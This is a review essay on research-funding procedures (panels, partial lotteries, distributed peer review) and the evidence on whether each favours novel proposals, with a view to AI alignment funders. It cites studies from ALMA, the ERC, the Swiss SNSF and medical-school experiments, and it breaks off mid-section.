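# Do lotteries and distributed peer review favour novel research? Evidence from science funding and its use for AI alignment funders

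## How do panels, lotteries and distributed review choose research?

Most of the government agencies, charities and foundations that fund research choose projects by peer review. Researchers submit proposals, other researchers judge them, and the money goes to the ones rated highest. Over roughly the past decade, a few funders have changed this procedure. Some hold a lottery among the proposals that reviewers consider good enough, and some have applicants review one another's proposals. Supporters of lotteries in particular expect them to help unusual research, because they think expert committees prefer safe projects.

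The answer matters to funders of AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend and to detect when they do not. Nobody knows which approaches will still work on more capable systems, so these funders might want an exploratory portfolio, a set of grants spread over many different and uncertain approaches.

### One pile of proposals, three procedures

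Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and can pay for 20.

In panel review, the funder invites a group of experts to score, discuss and rank the proposals. ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, awards telescope time rather than money, but its old panels worked much as grant panels do. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) describes how six to eight reviewers first read and scored the proposals on their own. The observatory then dropped the weakest 30% or so, and the reviewers met to discuss and rescore the rest. In the pile of 100, about 70 proposals would reach the meeting. The panel would rank them and the top 20 would win, so the funding line (the rank or score below which the money runs out) would fall between numbers 20 and 21.

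Luck plays a part in panel decisions. The Research on Research Institute's *Research funder's handbook*, by Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues, mentions the chance make-up of the panel, the time of day, and a proposal's position on the list.

In a partial lottery, reviewers screen or rank the proposals and chance decides among some of them. For example, reviewers might sort 100 proposals only into fundable and not fundable. If 50 pass, they form the fundable pool, and a random draw picks 20 of them. Each proposal in the pool has a 40% chance of being funded, whether the reviewers thought it excellent or barely fundable.

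Many partial lotteries leave much less to chance than that. *A partially randomised approach to internal funding allocation* (Davies and Ingram, 2023) describes a small fund at the University of Leeds. Pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 26 applications. Fourteen applications failed. Six got a yes on every question, and the university funded them outright. Another six fell short on one question, and the university used a random list to pick one of them for the last of the money. It also funded five follow-up projects separately, so the draw decided one of twelve awards in total.

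In distributed review, the applicants in a round review one another's proposals instead of relying on invited experts. ALMA has used it for most proposals since 2021. Each lead applicant names one member of the team as a reviewer, and an algorithm assigns that person ten proposals close to their expertise. The reviewer ranks them from 1 to 10 and writes comments. Each proposal receives ten ranks, which the observatory combines into one list, and the reviewers never meet. If a reviewer fails to submit their reviews, the observatory rejects their own proposal. For the pile of 100 proposals, this produces 1,000 separate judgements from 100 people, compared with 800 first-round scores from a panel of eight. A proposal's result depends partly on the luck of which ten people read it and which nine other proposals each of them compares it with.

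Reviewers in such a system rank their competitors, so they have a reason to mark good proposals down. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes a remedy that the US National Science Foundation tried in 2013. Each applicant ranked seven other proposals, and an applicant whose ranking agreed with the overall one could move up by at most two places. Reviewers who mark down good proposals risk losing this bonus. But the bonus also rewards them for guessing what everyone else will think, which may disadvantage unusual proposals.

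### Where the draw takes place

"Lottery" covers several procedures. In *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024) classify them by how much of the decision is left to chance. The table follows their scheme and adds a separate row for a draw before review.

| Place of the draw | What reviewers decide | What chance decides | Funders that have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
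| Before review | Which of the drawn applicants to fund | Who may apply, or whose proposal goes to review | Feliciani and colleagues mention only a proposal |
| Among all fundable proposals | Which proposals enter the pool | Every award | Health Research Council of New Zealand, British Academy |
| Alongside a jury's own picks | Some awards, and which other proposals enter the pool | The remaining awards | Volkswagen Foundation, Austrian Science Fund |
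| Only at the funding line (a tie-break lottery) | Nearly every award | Which of the proposals too close to separate will win | Swiss National Science Foundation, Research Council of Norway |

The competitions in the third row vary widely. A jury might choose 90% of the winners and leave the rest to a lottery, or it might choose only 10%.

Holding the draw before applicants write their proposals spares the losers that work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey finding that lead researchers spend an average of 116 hours on a proposal to the National Science Foundation. Researchers at the University of Lübeck, who built a simulator of funding competitions, considered drawing first the most cost-effective design for everyone involved, according to Times Higher Education's *Research grant simulator says funding lotteries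 are best* (2023). Some academics advocate a full lottery, with no reviewers at any stage, but Feliciani and colleagues knew of no research funder that had run one.

### Why funders looked for alternatives

The most practical reason is that reviewers are scarce. ALMA needed 49 reviewers in 2011 and 158 in 2019, and each read about 100 proposals. The funders in the handbook by Bendiscioli and colleagues all said that applications were rising faster than budgets and that reviewers had less time for each application.

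Funders also worry that reviewers disagree. The usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from other things, such as who reviewed them. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed data from four Norwegian funders and found values between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review. Averaging the typical three to five reviews per application raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, the conventional mark for "good" reliability, the funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application.

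Low reliability does not necessarily mean that reviewers disagreed widely. The funder with the lowest reliability also had the smallest disagreements, about half a point on a seven-point scale. Its applications scored so alike that half a point was enough to change their order. Disagreement is also not always a fault, because reviewers with different expertise notice different things, and reviewers who all agree may share the same blind spots. Hesselberg and colleagues traced only about 3% of the variation in disagreement to stable differences between reviewers, so removing erratic reviewers would not help much.

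Disagreement among reviewers does the most harm near the funding line. Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss two analyses of some 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The first found that grants with better review scores produced more citations and patents. The second found that this held only for the top 2% of scores. Between there and the 20th percentile, where the agency's funding line usually falls, scores were essentially unrelated to these outcomes. Yet in one competition, applicants just above the line later received more than twice as much funding as those just below it.

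Some evidence also suggests gender bias in review. In a Canadian comparison that Gigerenzer and colleagues describe, men's applications succeeded 13.9% of the time and women's 9.2% when reviewers judged the scientist. The success rates did not differ significantly when reviewers judged the proposed science instead.

For novel research, the main concern about panels is that they may be too cautious. Bendiscioli and colleagues report from funders' experience that when money is short, or when a panel has to reach consensus, reviewers seem to favour projects that are likely to succeed. But Davies and Ingram cite interviews with six funding bodies whose main reason for using lotteries was fairness. A lottery designed to be fair might not change the mix of ideas that gets funded.

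### What novelty is, and what it is not

Novelty means how far a proposal or publication departs from existing work. It differs from risk, which is uncertainty about whether a project will work, though people often confuse the two. A plan to measure a familiar quantity with an untested instrument is risky but not very novel. Joining two well-understood datasets for the first time is more novel and less risky. Novelty also differs from quality, since a new proposal can be badly thought out. Later impact is what other researchers do with the results, which nobody knows when the funder has to decide.

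Funders who ask for "bold" research tend to want several qualities at once. *Quantitative indicators for high-risk/high-reward research*, an OECD working paper, treats novelty, basicness and generality as three marked features of such research. Evidence that a procedure funds riskier projects therefore doesn't by itself show that it funds more novel ones.

### How researchers measure novelty

Many studies measure novelty by looking for unusual combinations. For a published paper, researchers can check how often each pair of journals in its reference list appears together elsewhere. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a version that compares each pair's frequency with its frequency in a randomised citation network; other researchers count only pairs that have never occurred before. The same method works with keywords, such as the standard subject headings for medical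 papers, which is useful for proposals with short reference lists. Measures based on references will give a low score to a new idea with a conventional bibliography. In *Tracing the Endless Scientific Frontier in Publication Text*, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023) object that references show what a paper drew on, not its scientific content, and that some cited works had hardly any influence on the authors.

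Arts and colleagues also note that novelty scores built on citations overlap with interdisciplinarity. Some researchers measure interdisciplinarity directly, by the range of fields that a paper or proposal cites. This is a reasonable measure of breadth but a poor measure of newness, because a startling idea within a single field scores low, while a routine use of standard statistics on archaeological data can score high.

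Text distance measures novelty without using references. Software turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and researchers calculate how far a new text's list is from those of existing texts. *Unveiling Novelty Evolution in the field of Library and Information Science* (2026) warns that changes in terminology are often only superficial innovations. Text distance can mistake an old idea in new jargon for a novel one, or miss a new idea described in plain words.

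The disruption index uses what happens after publication. Let F be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both the paper and its references, and R the number that cite only the references. Then

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both the paper and its references, and 60 cite only the references, D is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.2. A high value suggests that the paper has displaced the work it built on, and a negative value suggests that it has developed that work further. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) classes the index as a measure of impact, not novelty, which seems right. The index also needs years of citations, and a rejected proposal that never becomes a paper has none, so the index cannot show whether a funder picked the more novel proposals.

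Novelty can also be measured by asking researchers about their own work. Applicants can explain what is new about a project in ways that reference counts miss, but they may exaggerate because they want the money. Researchers have less reason to exaggerate after publication. *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators* (Shibayama, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from this later stage to test the other measures. Authors rated 2,226 papers, saying whether each contribution was new, an improvement on earlier work, or neither. When a paper was one standard deviation further from existing texts, the odds that its author called it novel were about 33% higher. For rare journal combinations, the figure was 17%. These associations were real but weak, and they varied by discipline. The indicators were especially poor at identifying papers that contradicted the mainstream view, which is the kind of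 work cautious panels supposedly reject. Shibayama and colleagues advise using several indicators together and only on groups of papers, where the errors partly cancel.

*Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project* (Anajama, 2026) describes a larger test that relied on outside experts, the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge. More than 41,000 experts rated 37,480 recent papers, and thirty teams built tools to predict the ratings. The winner was an AI system that reads a paper's full text and references. But if experts undervalue certain kinds of new work, a tool that predicts their ratings well will undervalue that work too.

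### Selection effects and application effects

If the funder with 100 proposals replaces its panel with a lottery, the research it funds could become more novel in two ways. A selection effect is a change in which submitted proposals win. In this case, the funder receives the same 100 proposals but funds a different 20. An application effect is a change in who applies or what they propose, caused by the selection rule. For example, a researcher who expected a panel to reject an unusual idea might now propose it.

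Researchers can look for a selection effect by running two procedures on the same applications and comparing the winners. Application effects are harder to isolate because researchers have to compare different sets of applications, and funders rarely change one thing at a time. Bendiscioli and colleagues note that lottery schemes have commonly also used short, anonymised applications, and either brevity or anonymity could attract different applicants on its own.

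CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), guidance from a coalition for reforming research assessment, cautions that a lottery does not fix problems at the start of the funding process, because some people never apply. Lotteries do seem to affect how many people apply. Davies and Ingram report that applications for the British Academy's small grants rose by 32% after it introduced a lottery, though this figure does not measure how novel the applications were. A lottery can also discourage applicants. Of the twelve Leeds applicants who answered a survey, seven said the lottery had not influenced their decision to apply, while three said it had discouraged them, including one who almost did not apply.

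## Do expert reviewers mark down novel proposals?

Replacing a panel can shift awards towards novel research only if the panel was passing over novel proposals. Many people who study research funding think panels do this. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers reviewed the empirical work and concluded that it suggests a bias against risky research, though many of these studies use novelty as a stand-in for risk. The claim is hard to test because researchers need data on the losing proposals as well as the winners, and have to tell whether reviewers disliked a proposal's novelty or a weakness that came with it.

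### A blinded experiment with 150 medical proposals

In the best-known test, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, redesigned part of a real grant competition at an American medical school for research on disorders of the hormone system. The school asked for short proposals and received 150, which averaged about six pages and each had a single author. The best 12 won $2,500 each and better odds in a later round that offered $1 million in seed grants.

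The evaluators were 142 researchers from the school's faculty. Roughly a third had published on endocrine disease, a third had only co-written papers with someone who had, and a third had no link to the subject. Each evaluator received 15 proposals at random, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, or about 14 evaluators per proposal. Evaluators and applicants did not know one another's names, and the evaluators worked alone. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its impact on disease care, patients or research.

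The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had not appeared in any of some 21 million published articles. A professional librarian chose the keywords, about 12 per proposal on average, from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs, so if 6 were new, the share would be 9%. The researchers then turned these shares into percentiles, from least to most novel. Because the measure counts only new pairs of keywords, a startling hypothesis about two subjects that often appear together would score low.

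The researchers then estimated an equation of this form:

score = a × distance + b × novelty + evaluator effect + controls + error

Distance is how far the evaluator's own publications lie from the proposal's keywords. The evaluator effect allows for harsh and generous markers. The controls include the applicant's publications and citations, and the proposal's topic, length, and number of references and figures. Without distance, b was −2.67, and including distance changed it little. The most novel proposal would therefore score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one if they were otherwise alike. This is a large penalty, about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6).

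When Boudreau and colleagues divided the proposals into five bands by novelty, however, scores rose with novelty at the low end, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty. They suggest that reviewers reward a little novelty because a proposal needs some to contribute anything, but misjudge ideas far outside what they know. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worth less on average.

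Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, but they could not randomise novelty, which is tied to a proposal's author, topic and writing quality. The novelty penalty is therefore an adjusted correlation, and it depends heavily on the adjustments. Without controls, the novelty coefficient was −0.25 with a standard error of 0.20, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The researchers had control data only for applicants from the host university, which left 689 of the 2,130 evaluator–proposal pairs, or about 50 proposals at 14 evaluators each.

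The researchers are reassured that adding controls generally made the estimate more negative. If some hidden flaw in the novel proposals explained the penalty, controlling for more of their features should have shrunk it. That is a fair argument, but an estimate that grows tenfold with the controls also depends heavily on having chosen the right ones, and 50 proposals are few for so many controls. The experiment is decent evidence that reviewers penalise extreme novelty, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

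### Specialists are harsher, but not only on novel work

The experiment's other main finding is that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. This finding is more secure, because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random. Evaluators who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. On a finer measure based on keywords, the most distant evaluators scored a proposal roughly one point higher than the closest ones. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more flaws.

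Specialists were not especially hard on novel proposals, though. The effect of an evaluator's distance did not vary significantly with a proposal's novelty. A funder that replaced its specialists with outsiders could therefore expect higher scores overall, but not necessarily more novel winners. Uneven matching may be a bigger problem, since a proposal that happens to be assigned specialists can lose to an equally good one assigned outsiders. When the researchers ranked the proposals by their closest evaluators' scores instead of the average of all their evaluators' scores, the typical proposal moved about 32 places out of 150, but some of that movement is noise from relying on one person's opinion.

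*Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), a newer experiment, also compares kinds of expertise. In it, 354 evaluators assessed 101 designs from a NASA competition to design a robotic arm for Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station. Evaluators with expertise in several of the relevant fields rated the designs as more novel than single-field specialists did, and about equally feasible. Evaluators from neighbouring fields gave higher ratings for both novelty and feasibility, much like the generous outsiders at the medical school.

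The researchers also analysed 3,007 of the evaluators' comments, partly with a language model. They concluded that evaluators first check whether a design could work and then consider what it could add. They recommend having specialists do the first check and people who work across fields look for promising combinations.

The result suggests that some evaluators recognise novelty that others miss, at least in an engineering contest where entries are designs rather than research plans. The evaluators who span fields probably weren't just being lenient, because that would have raised their feasibility ratings too. But they might see novelty that isn't there, and a higher novelty rating doesn't necessarily mean a higher chance of winning.

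### When reviewers see one another's scores

The evaluators at the medical school never met, whereas members of a real panel hear what their colleagues think. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested how hearing colleagues' opinions affects evaluators' scores, using two competitions at an American medical school. One asked for health problems that computational analysis might help to solve, and drew 47 short proposals for prizes of up to $1,000. The other concerned the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body, and drew 50 proposals for five awards of up to $50,000. In total, 369 evaluators produced 761 reviews.

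Each evaluator scored a proposal alone. Most then saw a range of invented scores, presented as other reviewers' scores, and could change their own. Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. The scales ran to 8 in one competition and 9 in the other. A small control group saw only their own scores again, and none of them made any changes.

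These averages probably exaggerate the imbalance, because evaluators who had started with a very high score could not see higher ones. In the 430 reviews with middling scores, where evaluators could see either higher or lower scores, they cut their own by 0.63 points after seeing lower scores and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. The gap widened to 0.66 against 0.50 when the researchers compared evaluators who had started from the same score. So evaluators do seem to respond more to lower scores than to higher ones, but perhaps not by much.

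Lane and colleagues also looked at 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real scores. Evaluators lowered 40 of these scores and raised 14. In both competitions, 40% of the original winners would have lost their place. Explanations from evaluators in the microbiome competition suggest that seeing lower scores led them to go back and look for weaknesses.

Lane and colleagues use "conservative" to describe choosing proposals with few weaknesses rather than those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. They did not measure the proposals' risk or test whether novel ones lost more points. If novel proposals have more visible weaknesses, sharing scores will hurt them, but this is an inference. It gives some reason to think that novel proposals might fare differently under ALMA's distributed review, where reviewers do not see one another's rankings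 before submitting their own.

### Applicants with a record of novel work

The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's main funder of basic research, provides a larger test than medical schools' internal competitions. The ERC received about 43,000 applications between 2007 and 2013 and funded about 4,400. The test is also a demanding one, because the ERC set out to support "high-risk/high-gain" research and reminded its panels of this. Each panel had a chair and 12 to 16 members. The panel first judged 100 to 200 applications on a short proposal and a CV, then judged those that passed on full proposals with reports from outside experts.

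Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, analysed about 8,700 of these applications. They had no access to the proposals or the reviewers' scores, so they measured the novelty of each applicant's earlier papers. A paper scored for novelty when its references included pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and pairs further apart in subject counted for more. Papers scoring in the top 1% of their field and year counted as highly novel, and about 14% of applicants had published at least one in the previous five years. This measures novelty, although the researchers call it risk. They changed "risky" to "novel" in the title when they published the work in a journal.

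The plain success rates showed hardly any penalty. Applicants with a highly novel paper did slightly worse than average in the second stage, and there was no clear difference overall. The penalty emerged when the researchers compared applicants who were similar in number of publications, career stage, field, country, year and gender. Plain rates can hide a penalty because applicants who publish a lot are more likely to win, and also more likely to have at least one highly novel paper because they have more papers.

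The researchers' estimates imply that an applicant's publication record could change their chance of funding substantially. If the chance was 10% with neither a highly novel paper nor a highly cited one (top 1% by citations), it would be about 7% for a similar applicant with only a highly novel paper, 20% with only a highly cited paper, and 15% with both. Panels strongly favoured applicants with highly cited papers, and having a highly novel paper lowered an applicant's chance whether or not they also had a highly cited one.

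The adjusted figure is the right one for judging whether panels treat equally accomplished applicants alike, and it suggests that ERC panels did not. A funder that simply wants to know whether its panels reduce the share of novel researchers can use the plain success rates, which show roughly no reduction at the ERC. A lottery would ignore applicants' publication counts along with everything else, so the plain rates determine how far it would change the mix of researchers funded.

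The novelty of a researcher's past papers also only roughly indicates the novelty of their proposal, since someone who has published an unusual paper may apply for money to do something routine.

Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin's *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) found a larger penalty in a smaller scheme. SINERGIA, a Swiss National Science Foundation programme meant to promote breakthroughs, funds teams of established researchers. Outside experts rate each application, and a committee that knows who the applicants are gives it a final grade from 1 to 6. The study covered all 255 applications from 2008 to 2012, of which 114 won funding.

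Ayoubi and colleagues classed scientists as novel if, in the previous three years, they had published a paper citing two journals that had never been cited together before. At least 20 later papers also had to cite the same pair within five years, so the measure excludes scientists whose new combinations few others used.

Applications led by a novel scientist received grades 0.70 points lower than comparable ones, and their chance of funding was 31 percentage points lower. Here the raw figures also show a gap. Novel scientists led about 9% of the winning applications and 18% of the losing ones, so their success rate was roughly 29%, compared with 47% for everyone else. But only about 35 applications had a novel leader, so a handful of different decisions would have changed the result noticeably. The penalty may also not be uniform, because the average share of novel scientists on a team was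 highest among applications with the worst grade (24%) and the best grade (22%), and lowest among those in the middle.

Novel scientists in Switzerland were about 15% more likely than comparable colleagues to apply to SINERGIA. At the ERC, early-career applicants who reached the second stage and lost seem to have published fewer highly novel papers in the following years, while the winners published slightly more. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously interpret this as losers learning that novelty is not rewarded. But the evidence is thin, because the difference between winners and losers disappeared under a less extreme definition of novelty and also under a different measure.

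### Where novelty carries no penalty

Evidence from journals, which also rely on expert reviewers, mostly points the other way. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 Institute of Physics journals. It measured each manuscript's novelty by how rarely the journals in its reference list are cited together, focusing on the more unusual pairs.

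The journals accepted 32% of these manuscripts. After adjustment for other features, the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. Outside reviewers were mostly indifferent to novelty, though those at the physics journals slightly favoured it. Editors favoured it more. Among papers that reviewers liked equally, they accepted the most novel fifth 7 points more often, and at *Cell* 18 points more often. Manuscripts whose references were mostly familiar combinations also had a much better chance of acceptance overall, so the papers that did best generally added something unusual to a conventional base.

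The main weakness is missing data. Teplitskiy and colleagues generally calculated novelty from the published version of a paper, so they excluded rejected manuscripts that they could not trace to a later publication. At *Cell* this removed about half of the rejections. The physics publisher supplied records of 44,350 submissions, but the analysis included only 6,785. If novel manuscripts are harder to trace after rejection, the remaining sample makes journals seem more receptive to novelty than they are. The researchers had the original files for 2,778 *Cell* submissions, and in that subset novelty at submission still predicted acceptance, which makes a serious distortion less likely.

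Other work on journals is less encouraging. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied about a million articles from 2001 and found that novel papers appeared in journals with lower impact factors (average citations per article) than comparable papers did. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) summarises an analysis of about 700,000 publications, which found that journals took longer to consider more novel papers. These delays do not contradict the acceptance figures, since a paper can take longer and still be accepted.

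Differences in how the studies measured novelty may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues counted first-ever pairs of journals, as the ERC study did later. Teplitskiy and colleagues counted rare pairs and compared whole fifths of the manuscripts rather than singling out the top 1%, so their result is weak evidence of how journals treat the most novel work.

A more basic difference between journals and funders is also that papers have results that can persuade a sceptical reviewer, while grant applications usually don't. Reviewers could therefore prefer novel work once it is finished but still mark it down when it is only a proposal. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that peer review is not inherently biased against novelty, which seems right, but their evidence doesn't show that grant panels are free of this bias.

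There is less evidence from funders against a penalty for novelty. Veugelers and colleagues describe a French study by Carayol and Lanoë, which found that researchers with a novel record were more likely to apply to programmes for new areas of research but no more likely to win. Failing to reward novelty is milder than penalising it. They also describe a study in which Azoulay and others compared researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American medical charity, with similar researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health. The institute's researchers used more novel keywords and produced more hits and more flops. But the institute also gives longer grants and does not demand early results, so these differences may not be due to how it selects people.

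Researchers also disagree about whether reviewers differ more over novel proposals. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, state that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, which hurts them when funders average the scores. But Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for novel proposals, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found no extra disagreement over novel manuscripts. In those two settings at least, the main problem does not seem to be that averaging hides a few reviewers' enthusiasm.

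### How general is the penalty?

In grant review, the penalty falls mostly on extreme novelty. In the medical school experiment, it came from the most novel fifth of proposals. At the ERC, it shrank when Veugelers and colleagues counted papers in the top 5% for novelty instead of the top 1%, and it was no longer significant in the second stage. In the Swiss scheme, teams with only a few novel members did about as well as teams with none, but teams with more than two thirds novel scientists did clearly worse. Companies may behave similarly. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017), on panels that choose research and development projects, reports that some novelty increased the share of the requested money a project received, while too much reduced it.

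The size of the penalty also depends on how novelty is measured. When Veugelers and colleagues used rare pairs of journals instead of first-ever pairs, the ERC penalty was smaller and again not significant in the second stage. Breadth across fields seems to carry its own penalty. Veugelers and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 18,000 Australian proposals, which found that the more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to be funded. Even at the 49 journals that favoured novelty, manuscripts that drew on a wider range of journals did worse. A funder could therefore be fair to new ideas within a field and still turn away work that crosses fields, or the reverse.

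Most of the evidence comes from medicine and the natural sciences. At the ERC, the penalty was somewhat larger in the life sciences than in the physical sciences and engineering, where established researchers faced no significant penalty. Only 14% of the ERC applicants worked in the social sciences and humanities, too few to conclude much. None of these studies gives a separate result for computer science.

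Veugelers and colleagues emphasise that a novel record hurt early-career applicants more than established ones, but the overall estimates for the two groups are close and the difference is well within the margin of error. The contrast is sharper among applicants without a highly cited paper, where a novel record clearly hurt early-career researchers but had no significant effect on established ones. The journal version of the study, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), adds that the penalty was larger for applicants outside the top host institutions. The estimated penalty was also somewhat larger for women than for men, but women made up only about 20% of applicants and the difference could easily be chance. Overall, the ERC results suggest that a novel record does the most harm to applicants with few other credentials.

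## Why might panels choose cautiously, and when is that an error?

Grant reviewers could penalise very novel proposals for several reasons, and each would call for a different remedy. The cause may be how reviewers read a proposal, how the funder combines their scores, or pressures on the funder itself. The penalty might also be justified, if very novel proposals are worth less on average.

### How reviewers read unfamiliar work

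Boudreau and colleagues draw on psychology to explain why reviewers might misjudge ideas far outside what they know. Experts judge familiar problems well, but psychologists have found that their judgement can be much worse on unfamiliar ones, sometimes worse than a simple statistical formula. A reviewer who applies the standards of established work to a very novel proposal might therefore see faults that aren't there.

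The researchers reached this explanation largely by elimination. If evaluators had been protecting their own careers, those working closest to a proposal should have been especially hard on novel ones, and they weren't. If novelty had only made proposals harder to judge, the scores of novel proposals should have varied more but been no lower on average. Instead, they were lower and varied no more. Evaluators might also have disliked uncertainty, but those from other fields, who presumably felt less sure of themselves, gave higher scores. This evidence is all indirect, since the experiment measured scores rather than understanding.

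A simpler explanation for why specialists find more flaws is that extra knowledge mostly produces extra objections. An outsider can easily see the merit of a treatment for diabetes, but it may take someone who has used the method to see why it could fail. This would hurt novel proposals more than others only if they had more flaws to find or were sent to reviewers who specialise more closely in their topic.

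Criticism may also sway a group more than praise does. When Lane and colleagues asked evaluators to explain their final scores, 85% of the comments from those who had seen lower scores dealt with the proposal itself, compared with 74% from those who had seen higher scores. The researchers suggest that scientists learn to look for faults, and that reviewers feel less expert when they learn that others found more faults than they did.

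Carson and colleagues found no such imbalance when scientists chose between proposals that others had scored. Changing one reviewer's score from the midpoint to the worst possible hurt a proposal about as much as changing it to the best possible helped. These scientists had no earlier score of their own to defend, so criticism may carry extra weight mainly when reviewers are reconsidering their own opinions.

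### Averaging and the champion rule

Suppose five reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 9. Proposal A gets 9, 9, 9, 3 and 3, and proposal B gets five 7s. A's average is 6.6 and B's is 7, so B wins, although three of the five reviewers gave A the top mark.

A champion rule, often called a golden ticket, lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the others would reject. Any of A's three supporters could use it on A, while nobody rated B above 7, so A would now rank ahead of B. But low scores don't count under this rule, so a reviewer could also advance a proposal that scored 9, 3, 3, 3 and 3.

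*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programmes such a vote since 2017. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Reviewers would often be able to use the rule. In part of one Swiss competition, at least one reviewer voted above the funding line for 53 of 239 unfunded proposals.

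Carson and colleagues tested whether scientists would fund projects by their average score. They showed 313 biomedical researchers with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) real project abstracts, each with 30 invented reviewer scores. The researchers ranked four projects at a time for funding. They cared most about the average, but they also preferred projects that divided the reviewers, and would accept an average 0.1 points lower in exchange for one more unit of variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean). A's variance is 8.64 and B's is zero, so at that rate A's spread would make up for an average about 0.86 points lower. A's average is only 0.4 points lower, so A would rank above B.

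The preference was stronger for projects close to a researcher's own field and almost disappeared for distant ones. It also depended on the budget. In a second experiment, 250 other researchers picked four projects out of ten. When they then learned that they could keep only three, they tended to drop one with divided scores. When they could add a fifth instead, they showed no preference for divided scores. This fits the common complaint that panels become more cautious when budgets are tight.

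These choices were hypothetical, and only about 9% of the scientists contacted completed either experiment. Carson and colleagues also varied the spread of reviewers' scores, not the spread of the projects' possible results. A preference for projects that reviewers disagree about may reflect a preference for risk, but the experiments can't show that it does.

They also cannot show that divisive proposals turn out better. Wang tested this with 10,625 papers rejected by a large machine learning conference, most of which later appeared elsewhere or at least left a citation record. He compared rules for choosing which rejected papers to accept if the conference had taken 10% more papers, judging each rule by its papers' citations after two years. Choosing papers with the highest average scores beat choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer by 7.75 percentile points. The latter did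 about as well as choosing at random. Among 698 pairs of papers with identical average scores, having a reviewer who thought the paper good enough to accept made almost no difference.

This is a fairly strong argument against assuming that a lone supporter knows something the others have missed. It is weaker evidence about real golden tickets, because a reviewer who has only one might choose more carefully. Wang also measured average citations, whereas supporters of golden tickets hope for rare breakthroughs. Proposal A would not have counted as lone support, since it has three enthusiasts. Wang did rank papers by the variance of their scores, which would favour proposals like A. This did slightly better than a lottery, though the difference could easily be chance, and clearly worse than ranking by the average score.

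Averaging also penalises novelty only if reviewers disagree more about novel proposals than about others, and neither Boudreau and colleagues nor the large study of journals found that they did. Wang cites an experiment in which 605 experienced reviewers gave more scattered scores to riskier mock proposals, so averaging may harm risky projects more than novel ones.

### Preliminary data and visible failure

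Some of the pressure towards caution comes from funders. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) note in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* that funders expect preliminary evidence. A researcher continuing an established line of work already has results to show, but one starting a new line needs money to get them. In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, the medical school's competition awarded seed grants to produce early data for later NIH applications.

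Public funders also answer to politicians, and a record of steady, modest success is easier to defend than many failures and one major success. A funder with hundreds of projects can absorb failures far better than a researcher whose laboratory may close after losing one grant, but if officials expect to be blamed for failures, they have little reason to fund riskier projects.

Researchers adapt to all this when deciding what to propose. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, cite a survey of scientists who had received fast Covid-19 grants. Of these, 78% said that with steady, unconstrained funding they would change their research direction "a lot", and 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others considered unlikely. Respondents may overstate their boldness, but if their answers are even partly accurate, some of the caution in what funders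 support comes from what researchers choose to submit.

### Why reviewing plans differs from reviewing results

Gross and Bergstrom also show that caution can arise even if reviewers are rational, honest and indifferent to novelty. In their model, research is valuable when it changes what scientists believe:

value of a study = sum over possible results of (probability of the result × value of the change in beliefs it causes)

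Researchers and reviewers can disagree about the value of a study because they assign different probabilities to its possible results. A researcher deciding what to publish uses their own probabilities. If they are right, the result will surprise their colleagues, and the journal's reviewers will see it. Grant reviewers have only the plan, so they rely on their own probabilities and give no weight to the researcher's private conviction.

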